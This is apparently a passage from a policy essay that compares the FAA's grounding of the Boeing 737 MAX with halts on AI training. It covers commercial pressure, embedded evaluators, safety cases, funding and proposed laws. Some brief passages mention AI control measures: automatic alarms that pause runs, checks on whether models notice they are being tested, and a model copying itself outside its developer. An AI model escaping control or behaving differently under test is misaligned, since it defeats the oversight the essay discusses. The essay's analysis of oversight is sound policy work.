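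That day Boeing stopped mentioning December in its public statements and promised to support the FAA's "requirements and their timeline" with a view to a return in 2020. Its shares fell by as much as 2.6 per cent before closing 1 per cent down. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, said that people like him were adding another month to the schedule. Boeing's forecasts had therefore hurt its share price, because the FAA's rebuke led investors to expect a longer wait. Four days later Boeing announced that it would suspend production, and on 23 December its board removed Muilenburg. Sharecast's *Boeing's Q4 hammered by 737 MAX grounding and charges in space unit* listed his "ouster" among the quarter's setbacks.

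Boeing's forecasts were not necessarily all attempts to apply pressure. A listed company has to estimate its costs, and Boeing could not do that without assuming a date for the aircraft's return. Airlines needed a date to plan their schedules and crews, and American had just removed the MAX from its timetable until April. Boeing may also have believed its forecasts. But even an honest forecast puts a regulator under pressure once shareholders, airlines and suppliers have planned around it, because the regulator seems responsible for their losses when the date passes. In its email, the FAA was careful to refer only to a perception that Boeing intended to apply pressure.

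Boeing carried out its warning about production, so the warning was more than a negotiating position, but this did not speed up approval. The FAA lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020, eleven months later than Boeing had been hoping in November 2019.

### Why the pressure did not speed approval

The biggest change was in who checked Boeing's work. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of an aircraft meet the rules. Boeing staff had done much of this for the original MAX. In 2015 and 2016, one of these authorised employees and some Boeing engineers raised concerns about MCAS, including its reliance on a single sensor. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and they didn't. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal action against Boeing over "undue pressure" on staff who did this work.

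For the return to service, the FAA kept every such decision about the MCAS changes for itself, so Boeing could no longer influence the findings through its own employees. More than 40 FAA engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked on the review full-time, for more than 60,000 hours by the agency's count. The FAA also issued the final inspection certificate for each newly built MAX itself, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). It had earlier shared that task with Boeing.

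The FAA also left little room for dispute about when the grounding could be lifted. It listed seven safety issues and stated what Boeing had to achieve on each. For example, a single failed sensor must not set off MCAS, and MCAS may act only once each time the aircraft's angle becomes too steep. Boeing met the first requirement by making the software compare both sensors and ignore them if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A test can show whether the software does this, and Boeing's share price does not affect the result.

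Dickson's instruction about data suggests that some of the delay came from Boeing's own submissions, and pressure on the FAA could not shorten that part.

The FAA also had its own reputation to protect. On 11 December, the day before the meeting with Muilenburg, members of Congress questioned Dickson for hours about why the FAA had let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash. A third crash after a hurried approval would have been a catastrophe for the agency as well as for the passengers. The scandal therefore probably worked against Boeing's interests more than any single rule did.

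Even if the FAA had given in to pressure and cleared the 737 MAX a year earlier, most of the fleet would probably have stayed on the ground. US airlines operated 74, or 19 per cent, of the 387 MAX aircraft in service at the time of the Ethiopian crash. Other countries no longer treated the FAA's approval as settling the matter and would decide for themselves. Pilots and officials from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union evaluated the new design and training together in London in September 2020. The European regulator flew its own tests and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA, and China waited until December 2021.

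Not all the airlines that were losing money wanted a quick return to service. Southwest's chief executive, Gary Kelly, said he was glad to hear about Dickson's meeting. Airlines wanted the aircraft back, but they also needed passengers to be willing to fly on it.

These reasons applied in the autumn of 2019, when Boeing was pressing hardest. From March 2020 the pandemic left airlines with more aircraft than they could fill, so the last eight months of the grounding cost them much less than in an ordinary year. Boeing needed the cash from deliveries more than ever, but it had lost the airlines as its most persuasive allies. The 20 months therefore don't reliably show how long a regulator can resist a company under normal conditions.

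The FAA had not always been so firm. In late 2018 Boeing decided to stop fitting a copper foil that protected the fuel tanks of its 787 airliner from lightning, and it made about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA had approved the change. FAA specialists rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers overruled the specialists a week later, nine days before the Ethiopian crash. One FAA official told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he saw making the wings before approval as a way of gaming the system, since Boeing could then argue that scrapping them would cost it millions. Bahrami saw nothing wrong with it, because Boeing had made the wings at its own financial risk. The FAA responded very differently to Boeing's unfinished or undelivered products once two crashes had made its decisions public.

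### What the longer review found

Engineers found several problems that had played no part in either crash. Boeing and the FAA examined everything that could move the stabiliser and found that a failure inside a flight control computer could also push it to a dangerous position. The aircraft's safety would then depend on how quickly the pilots reacted. The FAA described the failure as extremely remote but required a repair. The aircraft's two flight control computers now monitor each other and shut off a false command.

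More faults emerged after mid-December 2019, the date Boeing had hoped to meet. In January 2020 the flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after engineers installed the new software, which had run on simulators without this problem. In April Boeing announced two more software faults, one that could move the stabiliser without the pilots' command and another that could disconnect the autopilot during final approach.

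Boeing had also run bundles of electrical wires too close together in about 12 places, which broke a rule on wire separation. A short circuit there might have made the pilots lose control of the stabiliser. The chance of this was small, and the repair would be slow because it meant reopening hundreds of finished aircraft, so Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave the wires in place. Of the decisions in the review, the FAA's refusal is the best evidence that money did not set the standard, because Boeing had a reasonable argument about the size of the risk.

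Boeing also found rags, tools and other debris in the fuel tanks and other interior spaces of about half of the roughly 400 stored aircraft it inspected. Workers polishing the engine casings had ground away some of the metal foil that shields the wiring from radio interference, damage that could have caused a loss of engine power.

Not all of this was due to the review. Some of the faults were manufacturing faults unrelated to the design the FAA was examining, and inspectors might have caught them if the aircraft had been flying. An airline would probably have noticed before takeoff that the computers had failed to start, but wires that are too close together can go unnoticed for years. Nobody can say whether an aircraft returned to service in December 2019 would have crashed for any of these reasons. It would have had more known types of fault than Boeing was then forecasting, and a version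 of the software that had not yet started up reliably on a real aircraft.

### How Boeing described MCAS

Before the crashes, commercial pressure affected how Boeing classified the MAX's software. Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was required. The FAA based the training requirement on the differences between the two models, so Boeing had an interest in keeping those differences small.

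Boeing staff discussed the problem in a meeting in 2013. According to minutes from the following month, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing presented it to the FAA as an addition to the speed trim system, which had moved the stabiliser on earlier 737s. This was technically accurate, since MCAS is part of that system, but it meant that FAA engineers gave MCAS little attention. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, citing the Department of Transportation's inspector general, reported that MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the agency.

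In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS that gave it more control over the stabiliser and let it act at lower speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual, on the grounds that it operated only far outside normal flight, as Boeing had described it before the redesign. The FAA agreed. Its flight test staff knew about the redesign, but the inspector general found that some of the engineers certifying the aircraft and the staff responsible for pilot training did not. The FAA settled on training that pilots could complete on a computer.

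A February 2021 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded, according to The Columbian, that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air accident. An international panel of regulators judged that if the FAA's specialists had known the details, they would probably have asked for a separate study, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. If the panel was right, the classification not only saved airlines money on training but also removed the step at which someone outside Boeing was most likely to find the fault.

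Boeing denies hiding anything. Its lawyer told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in September 2020 that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name, and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not concealed MCAS from regulators, but faulted how the company had communicated about it. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the inspector general and the international panel, neither of which the Democrats controlled, reached similar conclusions about what the FAA understood.

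The committee did find one fact that Boeing had not shared with the FAA, airlines or other pilots. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic".

On 30 January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the pilot training material remained valid. It proposed the lightest level of training, which consists of reading. On 1 March, the FAA official in charge agreed to evaluate the proposal but doubted that it met the definition of that level. Around the same time, an FAA office reviewing MCAS drafted a report that found no rule violations by Boeing. Ethiopian Flight 302 crashed on 10 March. In January 2020, while the aircraft was grounded, Boeing recommended simulator training.

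The 737 MAX gives a stronger reason to take narrow readings of rules seriously than any example from AI. Boeing may have complied with every rule as written, and the FAA's draft report found that it had. But the classification assumed that a system of the same type as an old one needed no closer look. That assumption was wrong, and Boeing had a financial reason not to question it. A developer that calls a new model a minor update of an approved one relies on the same assumption.

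### A deadline for cockpit alerts

Congress responded to the crashes by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its cockpit had a modern alerting system, which separates urgent warnings from lesser ones and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. The 737 had no such system. The requirement was closely related to the causes of both crashes, in which a failed sensor produced several warnings and effects at once and the crew could not manage them all.

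Boeing had expected to finish the last two versions of the MAX, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, before the deadline, but FAA reviews were now taking longer. In July 2022 Calhoun suggested that Boeing might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not change the law. The company also argued that giving two versions a different cockpit would confuse pilots who flew several versions. Relatives of people killed in the crashes campaigned against an exemption.

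In late December 2022, Congress exempted both models through a clause in a large spending bill. As conditions, Boeing had to add a further check on the angle sensors and a way for pilots to silence false stall and speed warnings, and fit both to MAX aircraft already in service.

The timing of this change looks suspicious, because Boeing already knew it was about to miss the deadline. But the change also tightened the requirements. The original clause applied only to aircraft certified later, so airlines would eventually have safer aircraft in service than it required. The FAA's greater care after the crashes was also one reason the two models were late, so a law meant to improve safety was about to penalise Boeing partly for a more thorough review.

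Boeing won relief from Congress in 2022 that it could not get from the FAA in 2019. The FAA had to decide whether particular repairs worked, and lobbying could do little to change test results. Congress was deciding whether to keep a rule, and it could openly weigh jobs, airline orders and the manufacturer's future. Boeing spent more than $10 million a year on federal lobbying throughout this period, but its threat to cancel an aircraft that airlines had already ordered may have mattered more. Congress could also act more easily in 2022 because the public was paying less attention and neither of the affected models had crashed.

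### The grounded aircraft and the halted model

| | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | Halted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key? | The FAA, and each foreign authority for aircraft on its own register | Usually the developer |
| Does the product still earn? | No. Airlines couldn't fly it and Boeing couldn't deliver it | Usually yes, or an earlier model does |
| How exact is the lifting condition? | Seven listed issues, each with a required result, plus existing design rules | Safeguards that the developer considers adequate, rarely with a pass mark |
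| Do foreign authorities check independently? | Yes, and several reached their decisions months later | No. Some government institutes test models, but none can keep a halt in place |
| How fast do rivals gain? | Over years | Within weeks or months |
| How visible is the harm? | Two crashes and 346 deaths | Mostly test results and incidents in computer systems |

Income is the only row in which the AI developer is better off than Boeing. Boeing's commercial revenue fell by 44 per cent in 2019, while the invented AI firm in the earlier example, which kept selling its halted model, lost only 4 per cent of its margin in the first month. Boeing also owed airlines billions in compensation for aircraft they couldn't use, whereas customers who pay an AI developer by use can't normally claim compensation when a better model arrives late.

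The other rows of the table show ways in which waiting was easier for Boeing than it would be for an AI developer. Airbus sold the obvious alternative to the MAX, but its order book stretched years ahead, so an airline that switched would have faced a long wait. Boeing still had more than 5,400 commercial aircraft on order at the end of 2019, nearly seven years of deliveries at the 2018 pace, and it won orders for 30 MAX jets at an air show in Dubai while the aircraft was grounded. Customers of an AI model can move to a competitor in days. Commercial pressure on Boeing was therefore mostly about cash, whereas an AI developer also risks losing its position to competitors.

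The table oversimplifies "Who holds the key." The FAA also had formal authority over the MAX when it certified the aircraft in 2017, but it exercised much of that authority through Boeing's employees. When an outside regulator relies on a company's own staff to test its product, oversight can come close to self-regulation without any change in the law.

The closest AI event to the grounding may be the government order that took two of Anthropic's models off sale for 18 days, starting in June 2026. Washington imposed both, but the order lacked most of the features that kept the MAX on the ground. Nobody had died, officials had published no standard for lifting it, and no foreign regulator was waiting to make its own decision. The quick reversal doesn't prove weakness, since a narrow software fix should take less time than redesigning an aircraft's controls.

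### Where the comparison misleads

The FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX stopped Boeing from selling an existing product and airlines from flying it, but Boeing could still develop other aircraft. It first flew the new 777X on 25 January 2020, while the MAX was still grounded. A training halt leaves an AI developer's current models on sale but stops the developer from training their successors. The MAX case is therefore better evidence about how long a government can keep a dangerous product off the market than about whether a company would stop developing a better one.

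The comparison can make AI halts look easier to sustain than they are. The FAA had decades of design rules to measure the MAX against, including some that Boeing had broken without anyone noticing, such as the one on wiring. AI regulators would have to write most of their rules first. During the grounding, Boeing could also gather the evidence needed to end it. It flew its modified aircraft and simulators for more than 4,000 hours, and the FAA analysed the results. A ban on all training could prevent an AI developer from doing the same.

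The deaths also gave the FAA support that an AI regulator might not have. Anyone who complained about the delay at a hearing had to do so in front of the victims' families. If a developer halts because of a test result, there are no victims, and each month without an incident makes the halt look less necessary, even if the halt is what prevented one.

In other respects the MAX makes the outlook for AI seem worse than it is. Boeing did not voluntarily ground the MAX after the first crash, and its chief executive was still defending the aircraft two days after the second. OpenAI and Anthropic began their halts voluntarily, before any incident had killed anyone. They may have had selfish reasons to halt, but Boeing would have had the same reasons to ground the MAX.

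Wrongly lifting the grounding order would have had worse immediate consequences than wrongly lifting a training halt. Nobody can pause an aircraft in flight while engineers investigate a warning light, but a developer that restarts training too early can stop the run again, as OpenAI did in September 2026. An early restart is therefore less reckless than an early return to flight, provided that the monitors work and the developer can still reverse the danger. Stopping the run would not undo the theft of model weights or bring back a model that had copied itself outside the company.

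## What could make a halt hold against the pressure?

A developer gives up almost nothing by promising to halt training, but keeping the promise later is expensive. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that looked best beforehand no longer looks best when it has to be carried out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. A government doesn't want people to build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway and the government pays for the defences. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government bound by a fixed rule can do better than one that is free to choose the best action at each moment.

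A safety policy can fail in the same way. Suppose the invented firm in the earlier example publishes a promise to halt, which wins it $1 billion of extra business from customers who trust it. The firm thinks there is a one in five chance that it will have to halt for six months, which would cost it $2.8 billion. The expected cost is $560 million, so the promise looks worth making. If the trigger then occurs, the firm has already earned its $1 billion and faces the full $2.8 billion cost of halting. Unless it cares about the danger itself, it will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more.

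Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, promised to define its ASL-4 level by the time the company reached ASL-3. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its policy gave broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The revision may have been sensible, but nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August while its largest training run was on hold. A rule that a company can rewrite during a halt gives little of the protection that Kydland and Prescott had in mind.

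In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the state's argument that OpenAI had asked the government to "tie them to the mast", as Ulysses had his sailors tie him so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the lawsuit has merit. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry, but not on rules for one company.

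### Conditions written before the halt

If a developer sets the condition for lifting a halt before it knows what the halt will cost, it can't adjust the condition to suit its finances. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases, which could serve this purpose. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that safety cases may also be useful for AI, both in companies' own rules and in government regulation.

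In September, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety documents it wants before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. They cover how a company trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended checking training data by hand, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and letting an alarm pause a run automatically. It also wanted developers to track whether models notice they are being tested, and to specify which results would block further training. Staff would write down any dissent, and the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would have to approve the run.

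A condition like this helps most against pressure from the cost of waiting, which grows every month. If the company hasn't shown that its network isolation works, that part of the document stays empty no matter how long the halt has lasted.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a pre-training delay like Anthropic's would need its own condition. A safety case for training is also harder to write than one for a finished product. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Before a training run, that system doesn't exist yet, and GPT-6.1 Astra showed how poorly one version's good behaviour predicts the next version's.

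The larger weakness is that the company judges its own safety case. By mid-November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, and wrote that its internal advisory group "may" review its decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Mowshowitz would like more people to have a veto, including the board and ordinary technical staff, because the three approvers OpenAI lists all sit at one level of management. Suppose each of the three has a 30 per cent chance of objecting to an unsafe restart. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If they all follow the chief executive, it stays near 30 per cent.

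### A decision-maker with nothing to sell

Some of the pressure to lift a halt would matter much less if whoever decides when to end it had no shares in the company, no sales target and no job that depended on it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given the decision to someone that independent. Anthropic's trust chooses most of the directors but doesn't decide when training resumes, and OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision under its framework.

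In his November essay, Amodei proposes giving some of this power to the state. He wants government-approved testing and outside audits that could block unsafe systems from deployment, as Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one developer's blueprint for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them itself. This might be faster and more independent than waiting for a private market of assessors to develop. The institute thought that liability for severe harm would give the other duties their force, but that the blueprint stated it only as a principle.

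An official with no stake in sales may keep a halt in place after the danger has passed, because she takes the blame if a restarted run goes wrong and gets little credit if it goes well. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a broader complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. The June order against Anthropic gives this complaint some support, since officials published no standard for lifting it. Requiring the official to state in advance the condition for lifting a halt, give written reasons and face an appeal to a judge would reduce the problem, though the judge would need access to people who understand the tests.

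### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access to a company, are most useful against quiet ways of ending a halt, such as scoring a test differently or deciding that a run is too small to count. In his September essay, Amodei wanted evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

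In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). OpenAI gave its reviewers less freedom in the summer trial.

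Evaluators with this access could report the day a training halt began and the day it ended, so rivals would not have to wait 22 days for the news, as they did in October.

Not every evaluator has METR's rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. According to CNA, Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

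OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carried a CNBC report. Two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and OpenAI disputed his description. Whoever is right, evaluators learn much of what matters from staff who are willing to talk, and some staff may now be more careful about what they say.

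#### Who pays them

Anthropic pays its other main evaluator directly. It chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report in The Standard. The American Conservative described Anthropic as paying Accenture $1 billion, which doesn't match AFP's account. Anthropic wrote that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

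On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter saying that AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment that depends on its findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, so Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business.

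METR is funded by donations. It reported in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, and it refuses money from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. It does accept free access to the companies' models for testing. Critics object more to its personal connections than to its funding. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and several METR staff used to work for the leading developers.

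A pooled fund for evaluators could be small. A 0.1 per cent levy on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would raise about $67 million a year, nearly as much as METR collected from donors in six months. If every developer paid by formula and a public body chose the evaluators, no company could threaten to stop paying an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

#### Can companies police themselves?

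In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argues that money is only part of the trouble with placing evaluators inside Anthropic. He expects that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns the same would depend on funders with a large stake in Anthropic. He compares the plan to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which later collapsed in a fraud scandal. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as his precedent, but Karpf replied that they are inside banks only because the government puts them there and backs them with the threat of heavy fines.

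Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

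Karpf is right that evaluators can report that a company restarted too early but can't stop it, and that a company that lets them in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. This is the most important point for a halt, and a company would most want to send them away late in a long one. But Amodei has asked for a law that requires embedded evaluators, so he and Karpf disagree less than they seem to. Until such a law exists, evaluators' main protection is that sending them away would attract attention.

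### Contracts and income that make waiting easier

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that Anthropic's computing commitments and quarterly guidance to shareholders give the company a powerful incentive against any pause, even one its own safety researchers recommend. It proposes forbidding the share sales until Congress has set up licensing, liability and financial backstops. Anthropic has already sold its shares, so the proposal could now apply only to OpenAI and companies that go public later.

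A milder remedy would be a clause in the computing contract that lets the developer postpone part of its payments to the cloud supplier, much as airlines often negotiate the right to postpone deliveries of aircraft they have ordered. The invented firm owes $3.5 billion a month and has a margin of about $3.03 billion in the first month of its halt. If it could postpone 15 per cent of each payment, its margin would cover the rest from the start, instead of falling $2.4 billion short over six months. The postponed payments would total about $3.2 billion over those six months, and a year's interest on them at 8.5 per cent would cost roughly $270 million.

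Suppliers would have reasons to refuse such a clause or charge heavily for it, since they borrow to build data centres and have their own payments to make. A supplier might also rent the idle capacity to a rival developer, which would lower the halted firm's bills but increase its fear of falling behind. A developer with weak sales could call its slowdown a safety halt to avoid paying, so the clause should apply only when an outside evaluator confirms that the trigger has been met.

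Income from the halted model lets the developer wait, but it arrives whether or not the developer is repairing anything. Building contracts deal with a similar problem by letting the client hold back part of the price until the builder has fixed the defects. A regulator could similarly hold back a share of the margin on the halted model, return it when the developer meets the condition for lifting the halt, and keep it if the developer restarts training early.

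A regulator would have to hold back a large share of the developer's margin to deter an early restart. If the invented firm restarted after five months instead of six, its margin would be about 4 per cent higher in every later month, worth roughly $2 billion over the following year. Holding back a tenth of the margin would give the regulator $1.5 billion after five months, which is too little to deter the firm. A fifth would be $3.1 billion. But the firm already can't cover its computing bill, and holding back a fifth of its margin would add about $600 million a month to the gap. Boeing's experience suggests that a company losing cash at that rate asks for relief more urgently. Holding back income makes sense only if the developer can also postpone some of its bills, and it would be unfair where the trigger concerned training and the model on sale was harmless.

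### A public record of contacts

When a government imposes the halt, the company can privately ask officials to end it. In June, the public learned what Anthropic had offered the Commerce Department mainly from Anthropic's own announcement, and about the negotiations from unnamed sources. If both sides had to publish a log of their contacts, the public could see who asked for what, and whether an offer unrelated to the danger came just before a concession.

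In many of its proceedings, the US Federal Communications Commission requires anyone who argues a case privately to officials to put a summary on the public record, normally within two business days. A similar rule for AI might at first require only the date, the people and the subject, because publishing some conversations about a jailbreak quickly would help attackers. It would also have to cover investors and competitors, since a call from Amazon's chief executive set off the June order.

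Such a log wouldn't help with a voluntary halt, because there is no outside authority for anyone to lobby. The nearest equivalent would be a record of what investors and suppliers asked about the restart and what the company told them. Companies would resist publishing this record, but they could show it to an embedded evaluator.

### Rules that bind every rival

A law that applied to all the leading developers would address the fear of being overtaken, which the other remedies do little about. In November Amodei proposed five principles for such a law: risk assessments before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety standards that developers must meet before they advance further. The principles go beyond his June proposals, which covered only release.

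The most specific of these measures is the speed limit, which requires a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Without it, a company could go from one generation to the next without a break if AI made research almost instant. A 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four, however fast the research went. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has imposed on itself would allow 26, and it slows the company little today because older models can carry on with the research. Someone also has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier", and under the voluntary version Anthropic decides.

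Investors did not object. Gupta wrote, citing CNBC, that Anthropic's shares rose about 9 per cent on the day of the essay. One day's trading can have many causes, but the shares would probably have fallen if investors had feared long delays.

OpenAI published its own proposal hours later. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and wanted the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To place the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity together with other tests, as Anews reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, then

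**Perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)**

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Developers can't easily improve a perplexity score by leaving out bad attempts, because every word counts toward it. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the values are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, citing TechCrunch. Developers teach much of that reasoning through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI stopped in August, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss progress from it. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its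 internal code, and the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

#### A cartel, or not enough

By early November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) had advised developers, in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, on the competition-law risk of slowing down together. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption for safety discussions, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

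The American Conservative treats Amodei's plan as the making of a cartel. It compares the plan to one from the Depression, when Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed government-backed trade associations to keep prices high. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large firms can influence common standards more easily than newcomers.

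The cartel charge fits some proposals better than others. A joint body run by the three leaders could easily write standards that suit them, and a fixed ceiling on ability could stop a challenger from ever passing them. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier does the opposite, because it slows the leader and leaves everyone behind it free to catch up. Whether Congress or the companies set the rules also matters. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), asks for mandatory national requirements. A cartel would normally ask for protection from stricter states and from lawsuits, but Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, with companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points, though he finds Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully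 inadequate".

Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). A permanent ban would remove the problem of when to lift a halt, but Congress could repeal it at any time, so it would have to withstand commercial pressure for as long as it lasted.

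American law can't bind Chinese developers. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, reported in September that President Trump had rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping had dismissed the call for one as a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier to agree on than a limit. A rule for American developers alone would still cover the rivals that could overtake a halted developer within weeks.

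### The halt that nobody declares

Any measure that makes a halt harder to end also gives a company a reason not to start one. Anthropic admitted in February that its old policy had this effect.

The size of the effect depends on how long the company expects to wait. Suppose the invented firm gets an ambiguous test result. If the model is dangerous and the firm carries on, an accident will cost it $20 billion. If it halts, it avoids the accident but loses the margin calculated earlier. A firm that cared only about money would halt when the chance of danger, multiplied by $20 billion, exceeded that lost margin.

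| Expected length of halt | Cost to the firm | Chance of danger at which halting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.75bn | 4% |
| 6 months | $2.8bn | 14% |
| 12 months | $11.7bn | 59% |

A firm that expected a halt to last a year would ignore a warning result even if the chance of real danger was as high as 50 per cent. The problem is worse when the harm would fall on people outside the company, because the firm doesn't count that harm unless the law makes it pay.

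If halts were easier to lift, companies would start halting again, but this would also let them resume training too soon. A better approach is to take the initial decision to halt away from the company. If embedded evaluators see test results as they come in, a developer can't hide a bad one, and a fine for concealment could cost more than the halt. A regulator could also make the first stage short and cheap, for example a two-week stop on any suspicious result, and apply the strict conditions only if the suspicion remains.

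The waiting period applies to every model that advances the frontier, so a developer doesn't have to admit that anything is wrong before it stops. Its weakness is that it ends on a set date, whatever the evaluators have found by then, unless the agency is willing to extend it.
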